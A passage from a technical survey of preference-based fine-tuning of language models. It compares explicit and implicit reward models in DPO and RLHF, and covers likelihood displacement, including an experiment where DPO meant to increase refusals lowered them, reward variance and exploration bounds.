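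Viano and colleagues prove a general version of this for the loss described earlier, which adds a squared rating term to DPO's. The number of comparisons needed for a given guarantee is proportional to the smaller of R²e^R and R² + v, where R is the largest possible reward and v is the variance of the rating gaps. With R = 5 and v = 1, these two quantities are about 3,700 and 26, a roughly 140-fold reduction.

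The saving will often be smaller in practice, because the exact size of a large gap doesn't always affect the policy much. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and β = 1, a gap of 5 gives the better one a probability of 99.3% and a gap of 6 gives it 99.8%. The difference matters more when the reference policy rarely produces the better response. If its reference probability is 0.5%, the same two gaps give it 43% and 67%.

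The ratings also have to be good. Another method from Viano and colleagues, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of the rating gap from the implicit reward gap inside DPO's loss. They prove that RDPO does no worse than DPO's guarantee even with bad ratings, if developers set the multiple according to how accurate the ratings and preferences are, which they seldom know. When Viano and colleagues swapped the two responses' ratings in 10% or 30% of the training pairs, a version that relied heavily on the ratings got worse quickly, while one that relied on them less was almost unaffected.

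With accurate ratings, RDPO was the best of the methods they tested in three of six comparisons on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and second or third in the other three. Their method with the squared term still beat DPO when only half the pairs had ratings. These tests show that ratings produce better models from the same number of pairs, but they don't measure how many pairs the ratings could replace.

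Developers can also learn more from the comparisons they already collect by fitting each whole ranking at once with the Plackett-Luce model, instead of splitting it into pairs as Ouyang and colleagues did. Zhu and colleagues prove that this gives more precise estimates when the dataset is large and the rankings follow that model.

The number of comparisons needed also depends on which pairs are labelled. Sun and colleagues conclude from their bound that the two responses in a pair should be fairly close in reward, since a preference near 100% reveals little about the size of the gap. Yet more varied pairs, such as responses to different prompts, worked better in their experiments. Both findings can hold if rewards depend on shared features, because a larger difference in a feature also reveals more about its weight. With a single feature whose true weight is 1, the information in one label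 is proportional to p(1 − p) times the squared reward gap, where p is the probability that labellers pick the better response. This peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where p is 92%. One label at that gap gives about as much information as seven at a gap of 0.5, or nearly three at a gap of 5. Nobody knows the gaps before collecting labels, but a reward model trained on a first batch could estimate them for the next.

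## Why do equally expressive reward models learn different things?

An explicit reward model and an implicit one can be trained from the same starting model, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. With enough parameters, either can express any reward, up to a constant for each prompt. They can still score new responses very differently, and we can't predict from the representation theorem which will do better. Rafailov and colleagues called for a more comprehensive study of how DPO generalises to unfamiliar inputs compared with an explicit reward function, a question they left open.

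In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) directly compared explicit and implicit reward models. They trained both on three preference datasets, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Neither kind was clearly better on held-out pairs from the training dataset, where the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of runs. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of runs. Across the distribution shifts they tested, the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

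The explicit model did not always do better. With the smallest language model and training data from Chatbot Arena, the implicit model did about 1 point better on two other chat datasets and scored 74% on a set of reasoning questions, compared with 62% for the explicit model. With training data from UltraFeedback, the explicit model did better on the reasoning questions, scoring 83% to the implicit model's 72%. The explicit model's advantage is therefore only a tendency, but it affects the policies trained with these reward models. When Lin and colleagues used each reward model to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and only to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

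### How one comparison changes other scores

Razin and colleagues looked for the cause in what a single training step does to the scores of other responses. An explicit reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h(x, y), its hidden representation of the prompt and response. Suppose that only the weights in that sum change in training. One step on a pair in which y_w beat y_l then changes the score of another response ȳ to a prompt x̄ by

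η g · ⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in similar directions. The score of ȳ rises if its representation is more closely aligned with the winner's than with the loser's. The words in ȳ affect this change only through its representation, and representations tend to encode meaning, so a response can benefit from a comparison even if it shares no words with the responses being compared.

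An implicit reward comes from the model's output layer, which has a separate list of weights for every token. For responses of one token, the corresponding change simplifies to

η g β² · ⟨h(x̄), h(x)⟩ · [1(ȳ = y_w) − 1(ȳ = y_l) − π(y_w|x̄) + π(y_l|x̄)],

ignoring terms of order η². The expression 1(ȳ = y_w) is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The last two terms in the square brackets are the same for every response to x̄, so they only add a per-prompt constant. What remains depends on whether ȳ is literally the winning or the losing token.

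Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and training includes one comparison, in which "yes" beat "no". The table gives the value of the expression in square brackets for four answers to that prompt.

| Answer | Current probability | Direction and size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 40% | +0.8 |
| certainly | 30% | −0.2 |
| no | 20% | −1.2 |
| nope | 10% | −0.2 |

The implicit rewards of "certainly" and "nope" fall by the same amount, so the model learns nothing from the comparison about which is better. An explicit model would move "certainly" above "nope" if their representations differed in much the same way as those of "yes" and "no".

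For longer responses, the implicit rule adds up a term for every pair of positions, one in the new response and one in the training response. The weight on each term is positive if the two tokens match. It is often negative if they differ and each would have been likely in the other's place, as is the case for many synonyms. Raising the reward of a good answer can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase of it.

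### Tokens that never appeared in training

Razin and colleagues formalize this as a difference between the two models in Theorem 2 of their paper. The theorem assumes that hidden representations stay fixed, that every training response is one token long, and that each model can rank all the training pairs correctly with some setting of its weights. Both models are trained by gradient descent with a small enough learning rate. The test pairs consist of single tokens that never appeared as training responses.

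Under these assumptions, both models' training loss goes to zero and their training accuracy reaches 100%. On the test pairs, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50% at every point in training, whatever the representations are like. The explicit model eventually gets right every test pair that the max-margin separator gets right. (The max-margin separator is the list of weights that separates the winning from the losing training responses by the widest margin.)

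For the implicit reward model, the proof shows that if a token never appears as a response in training, the gradient for its weights is zero, because the normalising term in the token probabilities cancels between the winner and the loser. Its weights keep their starting values, so two new tokens always have the same implicit reward, and Razin and colleagues count a tie as half right. For the explicit reward model, the proof uses a known result that gradient descent on separable data converges to the direction of the max-margin separator.

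The implicit model has separate weights for "certainly" and "nope", and some setting of them ranks the two correctly, so a lack of expressiveness does not cause the failure. The model fails because nothing in the training data moves the weights towards that setting. Its output layer behaves like the lookup table in the previous section, but with one row per token instead of one cell per response, and a row does not change if its token appears in no comparison. The model can still apply what it learns to other prompts. Razin and colleagues cite a result by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit models generalise well to new prompts when the possible responses stay the same.

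The explicit model's guarantee depends on the quality of its representations. If the language model's representation of "certainly" were no closer to "yes" than to "no", the theorem would guarantee nothing. Real training also changes the representations, and most tokens in a long response will have appeared somewhere in the data, so the theorem suggests a mechanism but doesn't show how much it matters.

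### Paraphrases

Razin and colleagues tested the mechanism with prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements with which a model can agree or disagree. They wrote four responses that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". They then trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts to prefer agreement, this time letting all the parameters change. Averaged over four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the accuracies were:

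| Responses | Explicit model | Implicit model |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, training prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Original wording, new prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased, training prompts | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased, new prompts | 100% | 1.9% |

An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned something that reversed the ranking of the paraphrases. The wording probably contributed. Both paraphrases that agreed began "My response would be", and half of the original responses that disagreed began "My judgement". A model that had learned to lower the probability of opening with "My" would wrongly penalise the paraphrases that agreed. This is the reliance on tokens that the theory predicts, but other paraphrases might well have given an accuracy nearer 50%.

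The differences were smaller on more realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained on either 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback or 1,000 from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. They used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit model | Implicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
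| UltraFeedback | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths problems from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

In the third row, implicit models trained on chat were 10 points better than explicit ones at judging maths and code, so neither kind is better in every setting. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this gap to future work. The last row is weaker evidence that implicit models hold up in new domains, since both kinds were close to guessing.

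In the first row, the explicit model leads by more than 10 points on the same kind of data it was trained on, whereas Lin and colleagues found no consistent difference on such data. Razin and colleagues suggest that new examples from the same source resemble paraphrases, because they share structure with the training examples but use different words. If so, more training data should help the implicit model by covering more wordings. Lin and colleagues trained on at least 22,000 examples in that comparison, compared with 2,000 here. The two studies differ in other ways too, so dataset size is only a possible explanation for their different results.

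Two other differences between the models do not account for the gap. An explicit model scores only the representation of the finished response, whereas an implicit one also uses the representations of unfinished ones. The implicit score also subtracts the reference model's log probability. The gap remained when Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on the representations at every token, and when they trained implicit models without a reference.

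### Is checking simply easier than writing?

A rival explanation is that an implicit reward model may have more to learn than a model that only checks answers, because it is also a policy. As in the earlier crossword example, checking a finished answer can be easier than producing one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument, though it mainly addresses why RLHF produces better policies than DPO.

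They first prove that RLHF and DPO should tie when the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, a version of the result described in earlier sections. With a reference policy, the proof also needs the ideal policies to lie within the policy class. Generating new responses does not break the tie, because a reward model's labels cannot add information about people's preferences beyond what was in the comparisons used to train it.

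The tie did not hold in experiments by Swamy and colleagues, who trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO as the optimiser throughout so that the choice of algorithm could not explain the result. They trained one policy directly on human comparisons. For another, they trained an explicit reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The second policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher, and the lead stayed about the same when they used smaller fractions of the data. A round of the reward-model procedure also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO, without any new human labels.

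They argue that this happens because the reward is a simpler function than the policy that maximises it, and neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples even when they could express complicated ones. Training the reward model finds a simple reward. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies.

Equally expressive reward models can learn different things even though rewards and policies correspond one to one, because computing a policy from a reward is harder than computing a reward from a policy. DPO adjusts next-token scores, which directly determine the policy, but finding the right scores from a reward for whole responses requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO's change of variables removes that problem from the training procedure, but the network must still learn the solution.

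Swamy and colleagues tested this on tasks where the advantage should disappear. Two-word summaries require almost no planning, and the extra round with the reward model improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. In another test, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. To compute this score for any post, a model would need the reference summary, which it could then output. The extra round gave no improvement in this test.

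The explanation based on tokens fits the ROUGE-L result about as well, because a model that relies on exact words should be at little disadvantage when the reward counts exact words. The two-word result is better evidence for Swamy and colleagues, because Theorem 2 predicts trouble even with one-word responses. However, short summaries may also reuse common words so often that few of their words are new.

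### A model that can check but not write

Razin and colleagues tested the rival explanation on a problem where checking an answer is much easier than writing one. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph (a network of linked points) that visits each point once and returns to the start. A proposed route can be checked by looking up whether each step follows a link, but no one knows an efficient general method for finding one. They trained both kinds of reward model on 1,000 small graphs, each paired with one ordering of its ten points that formed a cycle and one that did not.

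The implicit models could check cycles even though they failed to write them. They picked the valid cycle in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models, but produced no valid cycles when asked to write one for each training and test graph. That failure is unsurprising, since a random ordering of ten points traces a given cycle only once in about 181,000 tries.

Their Theorem 1 explains how this is possible. An implicit reward measures how far a response's probability has moved from the reference, not how high it is. A model can reward every correct response more than every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If a correct response starts with a probability of one in a million and δ equals β, the model can rank every pair correctly while that probability stays below three in a million.

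The factor is modest only when the margin is small compared with β. Razin and colleagues used β = 0.01. Predicting a 90% preference for a valid cycle would require an implicit reward margin of 2.2, or 220 times β. If the reference policy wrote random orderings, a policy with that margin for valid cycles over every invalid ordering would write valid cycles almost every time. A model can therefore rank pairs correctly without learning to write valid cycles, but it must learn to write them to match confident preferences across all possible responses. The test measured only how well models ranked selected pairs.

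This evidence bears on one part of Swamy and colleagues' argument. In their experiments, explicit reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than implicit ones, and they attributed this to the implicit model having to learn a more complicated object. The Hamiltonian test shows that a large difference in difficulty between checking and writing need not produce such a gap in accuracy. Theorem 2 shows that the gap can also appear without that difference, since a one-token answer is no harder to write than to check and the implicit model still fails on new tokens. The token explanation fits both cases, because every Hamiltonian response uses the same ten labels and so contains no new tokens.

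The other part concerns policies. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may help explain why RLHF's policies beat DPO's, the result that Swamy and colleagues set out to explain. They add that reliance on tokens could be another cause. A task with long, difficult responses and a limited vocabulary would help distinguish the two explanations, because only the first predicts a large advantage for RLHF there.

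### Fitting random labels

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) propose a third cause, which is that implicit models are too flexible. They replaced each training label in a set of human comparisons with a coin flip, so there was nothing to learn. They then trained explicit and implicit models from the same 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, with the same optimiser and learning rate, for three passes through the data.

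The implicit models' training loss fell almost to zero, meaning that they had memorised the coin flips. The explicit models' training loss stayed near the level of random guessing. On validation pairs with the original labels, the implicit models' loss rose well above that level, while the explicit models' loss hardly changed. The results were similar at every β tested.

Memorising labels is harmful with real data because some labels are mistakes or minority opinions. As the previous section showed, a policy that exactly fits one noisy label per prompt can score lower on the penalised objective than the reference policy. The ability to fit any set of preferences, which seems like an advantage in the representation theorem, makes it easier to fit noise here.

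Zhang and colleagues trace the difference to the output layer. The explicit model's output layer has about 2,000 weights, while the implicit model's has 103 million because it keeps a separate list of weights for each of 50,304 tokens. They conclude that the implicit family is strictly larger. But 103 million is only about 7% of the network's parameters, and the remaining layers could memorise labels too. Explicit models memorised less readily in three training passes at one learning rate, but this doesn't show that they are unable to memorise. A result from Razin and colleagues is also a counterexample to the idea that the size of the output layer decides how a model generalises. They tested reward models that read a response, answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. These models keep the full output layer, yet they coped with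 paraphrases as well as explicit models did. In both kinds of model, the score does not depend on the probabilities of the response's own tokens.

Whatever the cause, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of reward model affects the policy, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Ordinary DPO had an average win rate of 63.3%. Three rounds of generating and labelling new responses raised it to 66.8% when the implicit model supplied the labels and to 72.7% when an explicit one did. By that measure, the explicit model accounts for about 6 of the 9 points gained, and the new responses account for the rest.

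They also tried transferring what the explicit model had learned without generating new responses. Their method, DP3O, scores the original pairs with the explicit model and trains the policy to match its predicted probabilities, such as 70%, in combination with the original labels. The win rate rose to 68.0%, and the policy's implicit reward predicted preferences better than DPO's. Part of the gain may come from replacing all-or-nothing labels with probabilities, but an implicit model's probabilities worked less well than an explicit model's. DP3O used the same network, responses and form of reward as DPO, so the policy could already express a more accurate implicit reward, but training on the original labels alone had not produced it.

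## Does training find the best policy that exists?

The results with DP3O suggest that ordinary DPO training can stop before reaching a policy that the model can express. Even if a model can express the best policy and the comparisons are enough to determine it, training still has to reach that policy from the reference policy through many small changes to the parameters. DPO and reinforcement learning can both fail to do so, for different reasons.

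### Ranking accuracy

One simple check on DPO is whether the trained policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the share of pairs that pass this check the policy's ranking accuracy. Ranking accuracy can be much lower than the accuracy of the implicit reward, as it was for Liu, Liu and Cohan's Mistral model.

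Perfect ranking accuracy would be the wrong target, because the optimal policy can itself prefer the worse response. Chen and colleagues therefore worked out what an ideal policy would score. If a share α of raters prefer y_w to y_l, the optimal policy satisfies

π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = (π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) · (α / (1 − α))^(1/β).

They applied this to a set of AlpacaFarm comparisons with four votes per pair, for β from 0.01 to 10, and compared the results with publicly available models.

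| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal policy, lowest over β | Ideal policy, median over β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 90% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 91% | 99% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 67% | 93% |

Preferred responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers a response's probability, which is probably why the models score below 50%. Adjusting for length raises the scores to 53% or 54%. DPO seems to have hardly changed the rankings. On the same data, Tulu 2 scored 41.9% before DPO and 42.1% after, and Zephyr went from 41.5% to 42.1%.

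The table exaggerates how badly training failed. The ideal policy fits every test pair exactly, which we can't expect of a model trained on other data. The calculation also treats a unanimous vote of four raters as a preference of about 99.9%. With β = 0.1, that multiplies the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by e^69, enough to reverse almost any ranking. If the true preference were 90%, the factor would be e^22.

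Chen and colleagues provide better evidence from their own training runs, because they measured rankings on the same pairs they used for training. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness data. When Pythia's validation loss was at its lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly, even though the training loss had fallen steadily.

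### How the loss falls without correcting a ranking

Let c be log(π_ref(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)), which is positive when the reference policy ranks the pair wrongly. To correct the ranking, the implicit reward gap has to reach βc. Chen and colleagues express this in terms of the DPO loss for that pair, which must fall to −log σ(βc) or lower. The table gives this threshold for β = 0.1. Its last column shows the share of raters who must prefer y_w before even the ideal policy corrects the ranking.

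| c | Loss needed to correct the ranking | Preference needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

Every pair starts with a loss of log 2, or 0.69. When c is 20, the loss can fall from 0.69 to 0.14 while the ranking stays wrong. c can easily be that large. If each token lowers a response's log probability by about 1, the rejected response only has to be 20 tokens shorter than the preferred one.

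Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that DPO's objective is ill-suited to correcting rankings, but the KL penalty is meant to make large changes hard. When c is 50, the ideal policy keeps the wrong ranking unless 99.3% of raters disagree with it, so a wrong ranking does not prove that training missed the optimum. In their runs, longer training did correct many more rankings, but only well after the validation loss had started to rise. The optimiser could therefore fit the training pairs, but the developers of a real model would have stopped training by then because the fit no longer carried over to new pairs.

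IPO can reach zero loss and still misrank some pairs. With β = 0.1, its target for the log-ratio gap is 5, so any pair with c above 5 stays misranked.

Higher ranking accuracy also does not guarantee better responses. Early in Pythia's training, its ranking accuracy rose along with the win rate of its own responses, as judged by GPT-4. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still decreasing. Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the gaps too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

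### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends on the gap between the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and this gap can grow while both probabilities fall. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. Suppose both responses start at 40%, and training lowers the preferred one to 20% and the rejected one to 2%. The loss has improved, but other responses have gained 58 percentage points. Whether this is harmful depends on what those responses are.

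An unrestricted policy has a separate adjustable score for every response, so a gradient step on a single pair raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, and the winner's probability always goes up. In a language model, however, the scores share parameters, because each is the inner product of the same hidden representation and one token's vector in the output layer. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden representation in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Every other token's score rises or falls according to how well its vector aligns with that direction.

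In a made-up example, each token has two numbers, the first of which roughly represents agreement. The direction of movement is (−1, 0) − (−2, 1) = (1, −1), and the tokens' own numbers stay fixed.

| Token | Its numbers | Change in score per step | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0) | −1 | 80% | 51.5% | 12.8% |
| Never | (−2, 1) | −3 | 10% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
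| Yes | (1, 0) | +1 | 10% | 47.6% | 87.2% |

"Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so training the model away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes". The loss still falls at each step because "No" keeps becoming more likely relative to "Never".

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They trained each model with DPO on one prompt from the Persona dataset, with single-token answers. They then averaged the largest fall in the preferred token's probability over ten prompts. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. For Gemma-2B, it fell from 65% to 44%. The fall can also be harmless, as when Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No". The probability of "Yes" dropped from 99% to 3%, but it moved to variants such as "yes".

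Earlier researchers blamed displacement on limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples or responses with many tokens. But displacement also occurred in an experiment with one prompt and one-token answers, so none of these is a necessary cause.

For longer responses, the hidden representations matter as well. Let H_w be the sum of the model's hidden representations over the positions of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues' analysis of gradient training leads to a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity):

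⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖².

In their theory, pairs with higher scores cause more displacement. They tested this by training models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each set chosen from a different part of the score range. The log probability of the preferred responses fell more with higher scores and rose with the lowest scores. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

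### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

To see whether displacement could matter for safety, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and the researchers treated refusals as better. When both or neither of the responses refused, a reward model chose between them. The researchers then ran DPO on these pairs.

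On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts. Nothing in the training data rewarded helpfulness, so a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

The models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. Learning to prefer one refusal to the other moved probability away from both and towards compliance, much as learning to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes". A policy that refuses every request and ranks every pair correctly would have fitted the data just as well. But the comparisons on those prompts never included a harmful answer, so the loss did not favour that policy over one that complies, and the network's shared parameters led training towards the worse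 of the two.

Razin and colleagues compared three repairs:

- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but with more than that the refusal rates fell again.
- Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred response's probability prevented the fall, but raised refusals less than filtering did.
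- Training on a separate set of responses, written by a variety of models and labelled by people, avoided both displacement and the fall in refusals.

Filtering worked best on the original data, but it discarded at least 85% of it. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have low scores, so much of the benefit may come from keeping the comparisons that bear on refusal. A developer who can label refusals could select those pairs without computing any score. The score would be more useful where nobody knows in advance which differences matter, but Razin and colleagues leave such tests to future work. They also note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless there.

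### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

In RLHF, the reward model scores the policy's own responses, so it can penalise "Yes" if that starts to replace "No". But reinforcement learning can be extremely slow, even with a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly.

Take two responses whose rewards differ by Δ, let p be the probability of the better one, and ignore the KL penalty for now. The expected reward is pΔ plus a constant. If the policy's only parameter is the log odds of the better response, the gradient of the expected reward is

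p(1 − p) · Δ.

At p = 0.01, a reward gap of 1 gives a gradient of 0.0099, and a gap of 0.01 gives 0.000099. Both reward models rank the responses correctly, but the second gives a gradient a hundred times smaller. With very small steps along the exact gradient, raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 108 units of training time with the larger gap and about 10,800 with the smaller one.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Its key quantity is the reward variance, which is how much the reward varies across the policy's own responses to a prompt. In the example, it is p(1 − p)Δ². The reward variance is small if the reward model barely separates the responses that the policy is likely to generate, however well it separates the rest. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change it.

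Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound scales as the variance to the power −1/3, with the variance averaged over the training prompts at the start of training. It covers any language model that produces tokens through a softmax. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient both small and slow to change, so it can't grow quickly. The bound is conservative. In the example, lowering the gap from 1 to 0.01 reduces the variance 10,000-fold, which raises the bound by a factor of about 22, while the actual time grows by a factor of 100.

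Theorem 2 shows that, for policies that store each response separately, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve the true reward, while training with a model that gets almost every ranking wrong can be fast. The inaccurate model works quickly because it gives a high reward to a single good response. Training soon concentrates on that response, so the errors in ranking the others hardly matter.

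A higher learning rate would solve the problem if every prompt had equally small gaps. But the same rate applies to all prompts, and one that suits those with the smallest gaps could be far too high for the others.

A more serious limit is that a model which has learned the true reward up to a per-prompt constant cannot have shrunk the gaps between responses. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 0.01 predicts a preference of 50.25% and a gap of 1 predicts 73%, and enough comparisons would tell these apart. Such a model's rewards have low variance only if people are nearly indifferent between the likely responses, or if the much better ones are rare.

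Training on the true reward can still be slow. In experiments, Razin and colleagues used a publicly available reward model as the true reward and trained five others to imitate its preferences. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their ranking. They put all the rewards on the same scale and used each to train Pythia 2.8B.

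| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained reward models | 0.314 to 0.630 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the reward with smaller gaps improved the policy much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Over the first pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to have low variance, so the exact values mean little.

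With longer training, the advantage of the less accurate reward models faded, and the true reward could start to fall as the policy exploited their errors. High variance does not help if the reward model favors the wrong outputs. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the true reward. The best reward model also depended on the language model being trained, because variance depends on what the policy writes. In best-of-n selection, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

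### Slow progress and convergence

Does reinforcement learning at least arrive in the end? With two responses it does. Write ℓ for the log odds of the better response and ℓ_ref for its value under the reference policy. With the KL penalty included, the gradient is

p(1 − p) · (Δ − β(ℓ − ℓ_ref)).

This is zero only at ℓ = ℓ_ref + Δ/β, the optimal policy from the first section, so exact training could not settle anywhere else, though it may take a very long time to get there. Without the penalty, if Δ is 1, a better response that starts with a probability of one in a million takes about a million units of time to reach 50%. The upper bound in Theorem 2 also grows in proportion to one over the good response's starting probability.

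The flat stretch comes from the factor p(1 − p). This factor makes the objective non-concave even for policies that store each response separately, and Razin and colleagues report that this has made it hard to prove fast convergence. In theory, a method called natural policy gradient removes the problem. In the example, it divides the gradient by p(1 − p), so the one-in-a-million response reaches 50% after about 14 units of time instead of a million. But the general method has to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which means 6.4 × 10^19 entries for a model with 8 billion parameters.

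DPO is easier to analyse. If the implicit reward is linear in the parameters, the DPO loss is a logistic regression loss, which is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. This guarantee does not hold for a network whose hidden representations also change during training. Even where it holds, it ensures only that the loss gets as low as it can, and displacement can occur while the loss is falling.

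In practice, RLHF may fall short of the optimal policy mostly because training is too short, as was the case in Ziegler and colleagues' test with a known reward. But in that test, the starting model could already satisfy the reward some of the time.

### Finding responses that the policy rarely writes

The calculations above use exact gradients. Real training estimates them from samples, which provide no reward information about responses that were not sampled, and natural policy gradient does not fix this. A response with a probability of one in a million takes a million samples on average to appear, and 100,000 samples will miss it about 90% of the time.

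The loss from missing a response depends on β. Suppose the rare response has reward 1 and everything else has reward 0. With β = 0.1, the penalty is so strong that even the best policy writes the rare response only about 2% of the time, and missing it lowers the penalised objective by 0.002. With β = 0.05, the best policy writes it 99.8% of the time, and missing it lowers the objective by 0.31. Exploration therefore matters most when developers want the policy to move far from its starting point, for instance to find proofs that the base model almost never writes.

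Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how much the base model limits this search. They measure coverage as the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this factor is at most e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 485 million for β = 0.05. They consider policies whose log-ratios are linear in d features, and algorithms that learn about the model only by sampling from it.

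Theorem 2.1 in their paper is that, on the hardest problems of this kind, an algorithm has two options. It can ask for the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text, or it can draw a number of samples at least of the order of the smallest of

e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)) and the coverage factor.

The proof uses a problem in which one good response is hidden among many. An algorithm can search through parameter settings until one makes the hidden response likely, which takes time exponential in d, or it can sample from the base model until the response turns up. The theorem counts samples, so it doesn't rely on any unproven assumption about which computations are hard. It applies to every training rule except those that use something other than samples, such as the model's internal weights.

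However, the number of reward labels people must supply need not depend on coverage. Foster and colleagues cite a proof that online DPO can need about as many labelled responses as the coverage factor, because it requests labels for whatever responses it generates. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses from the base model but requests rewards only when a pair's features differ enough from those of earlier pairs. It then fits a reward function to the labels and uses it to choose among further samples from the base model. SpannerSampling still needs more samples as the coverage factor grows, but not more labels.

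The reduction in labels depends on the number of features, d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee requires d²/β² labels for an error of β. With β = 0.1, this is below 22,000 only if there are fewer than about 15 features. With β = 0.05, it is below 485 million for up to about 1,100 features. Foster and colleagues say that extending the method to nonlinear policies is perhaps the most important question they leave open.

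Exploring one token at a time could also reduce the number of samples. The coverage factor for a whole response can grow exponentially with its length, but Foster and colleagues give an algorithm for which the number of samples depends instead on the largest factor for a single token. The algorithm requires the best policy to be a linear softmax at every token. As explained earlier, a reward that is linear in the features does not guarantee this.

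### A lower bound that lost its assumption

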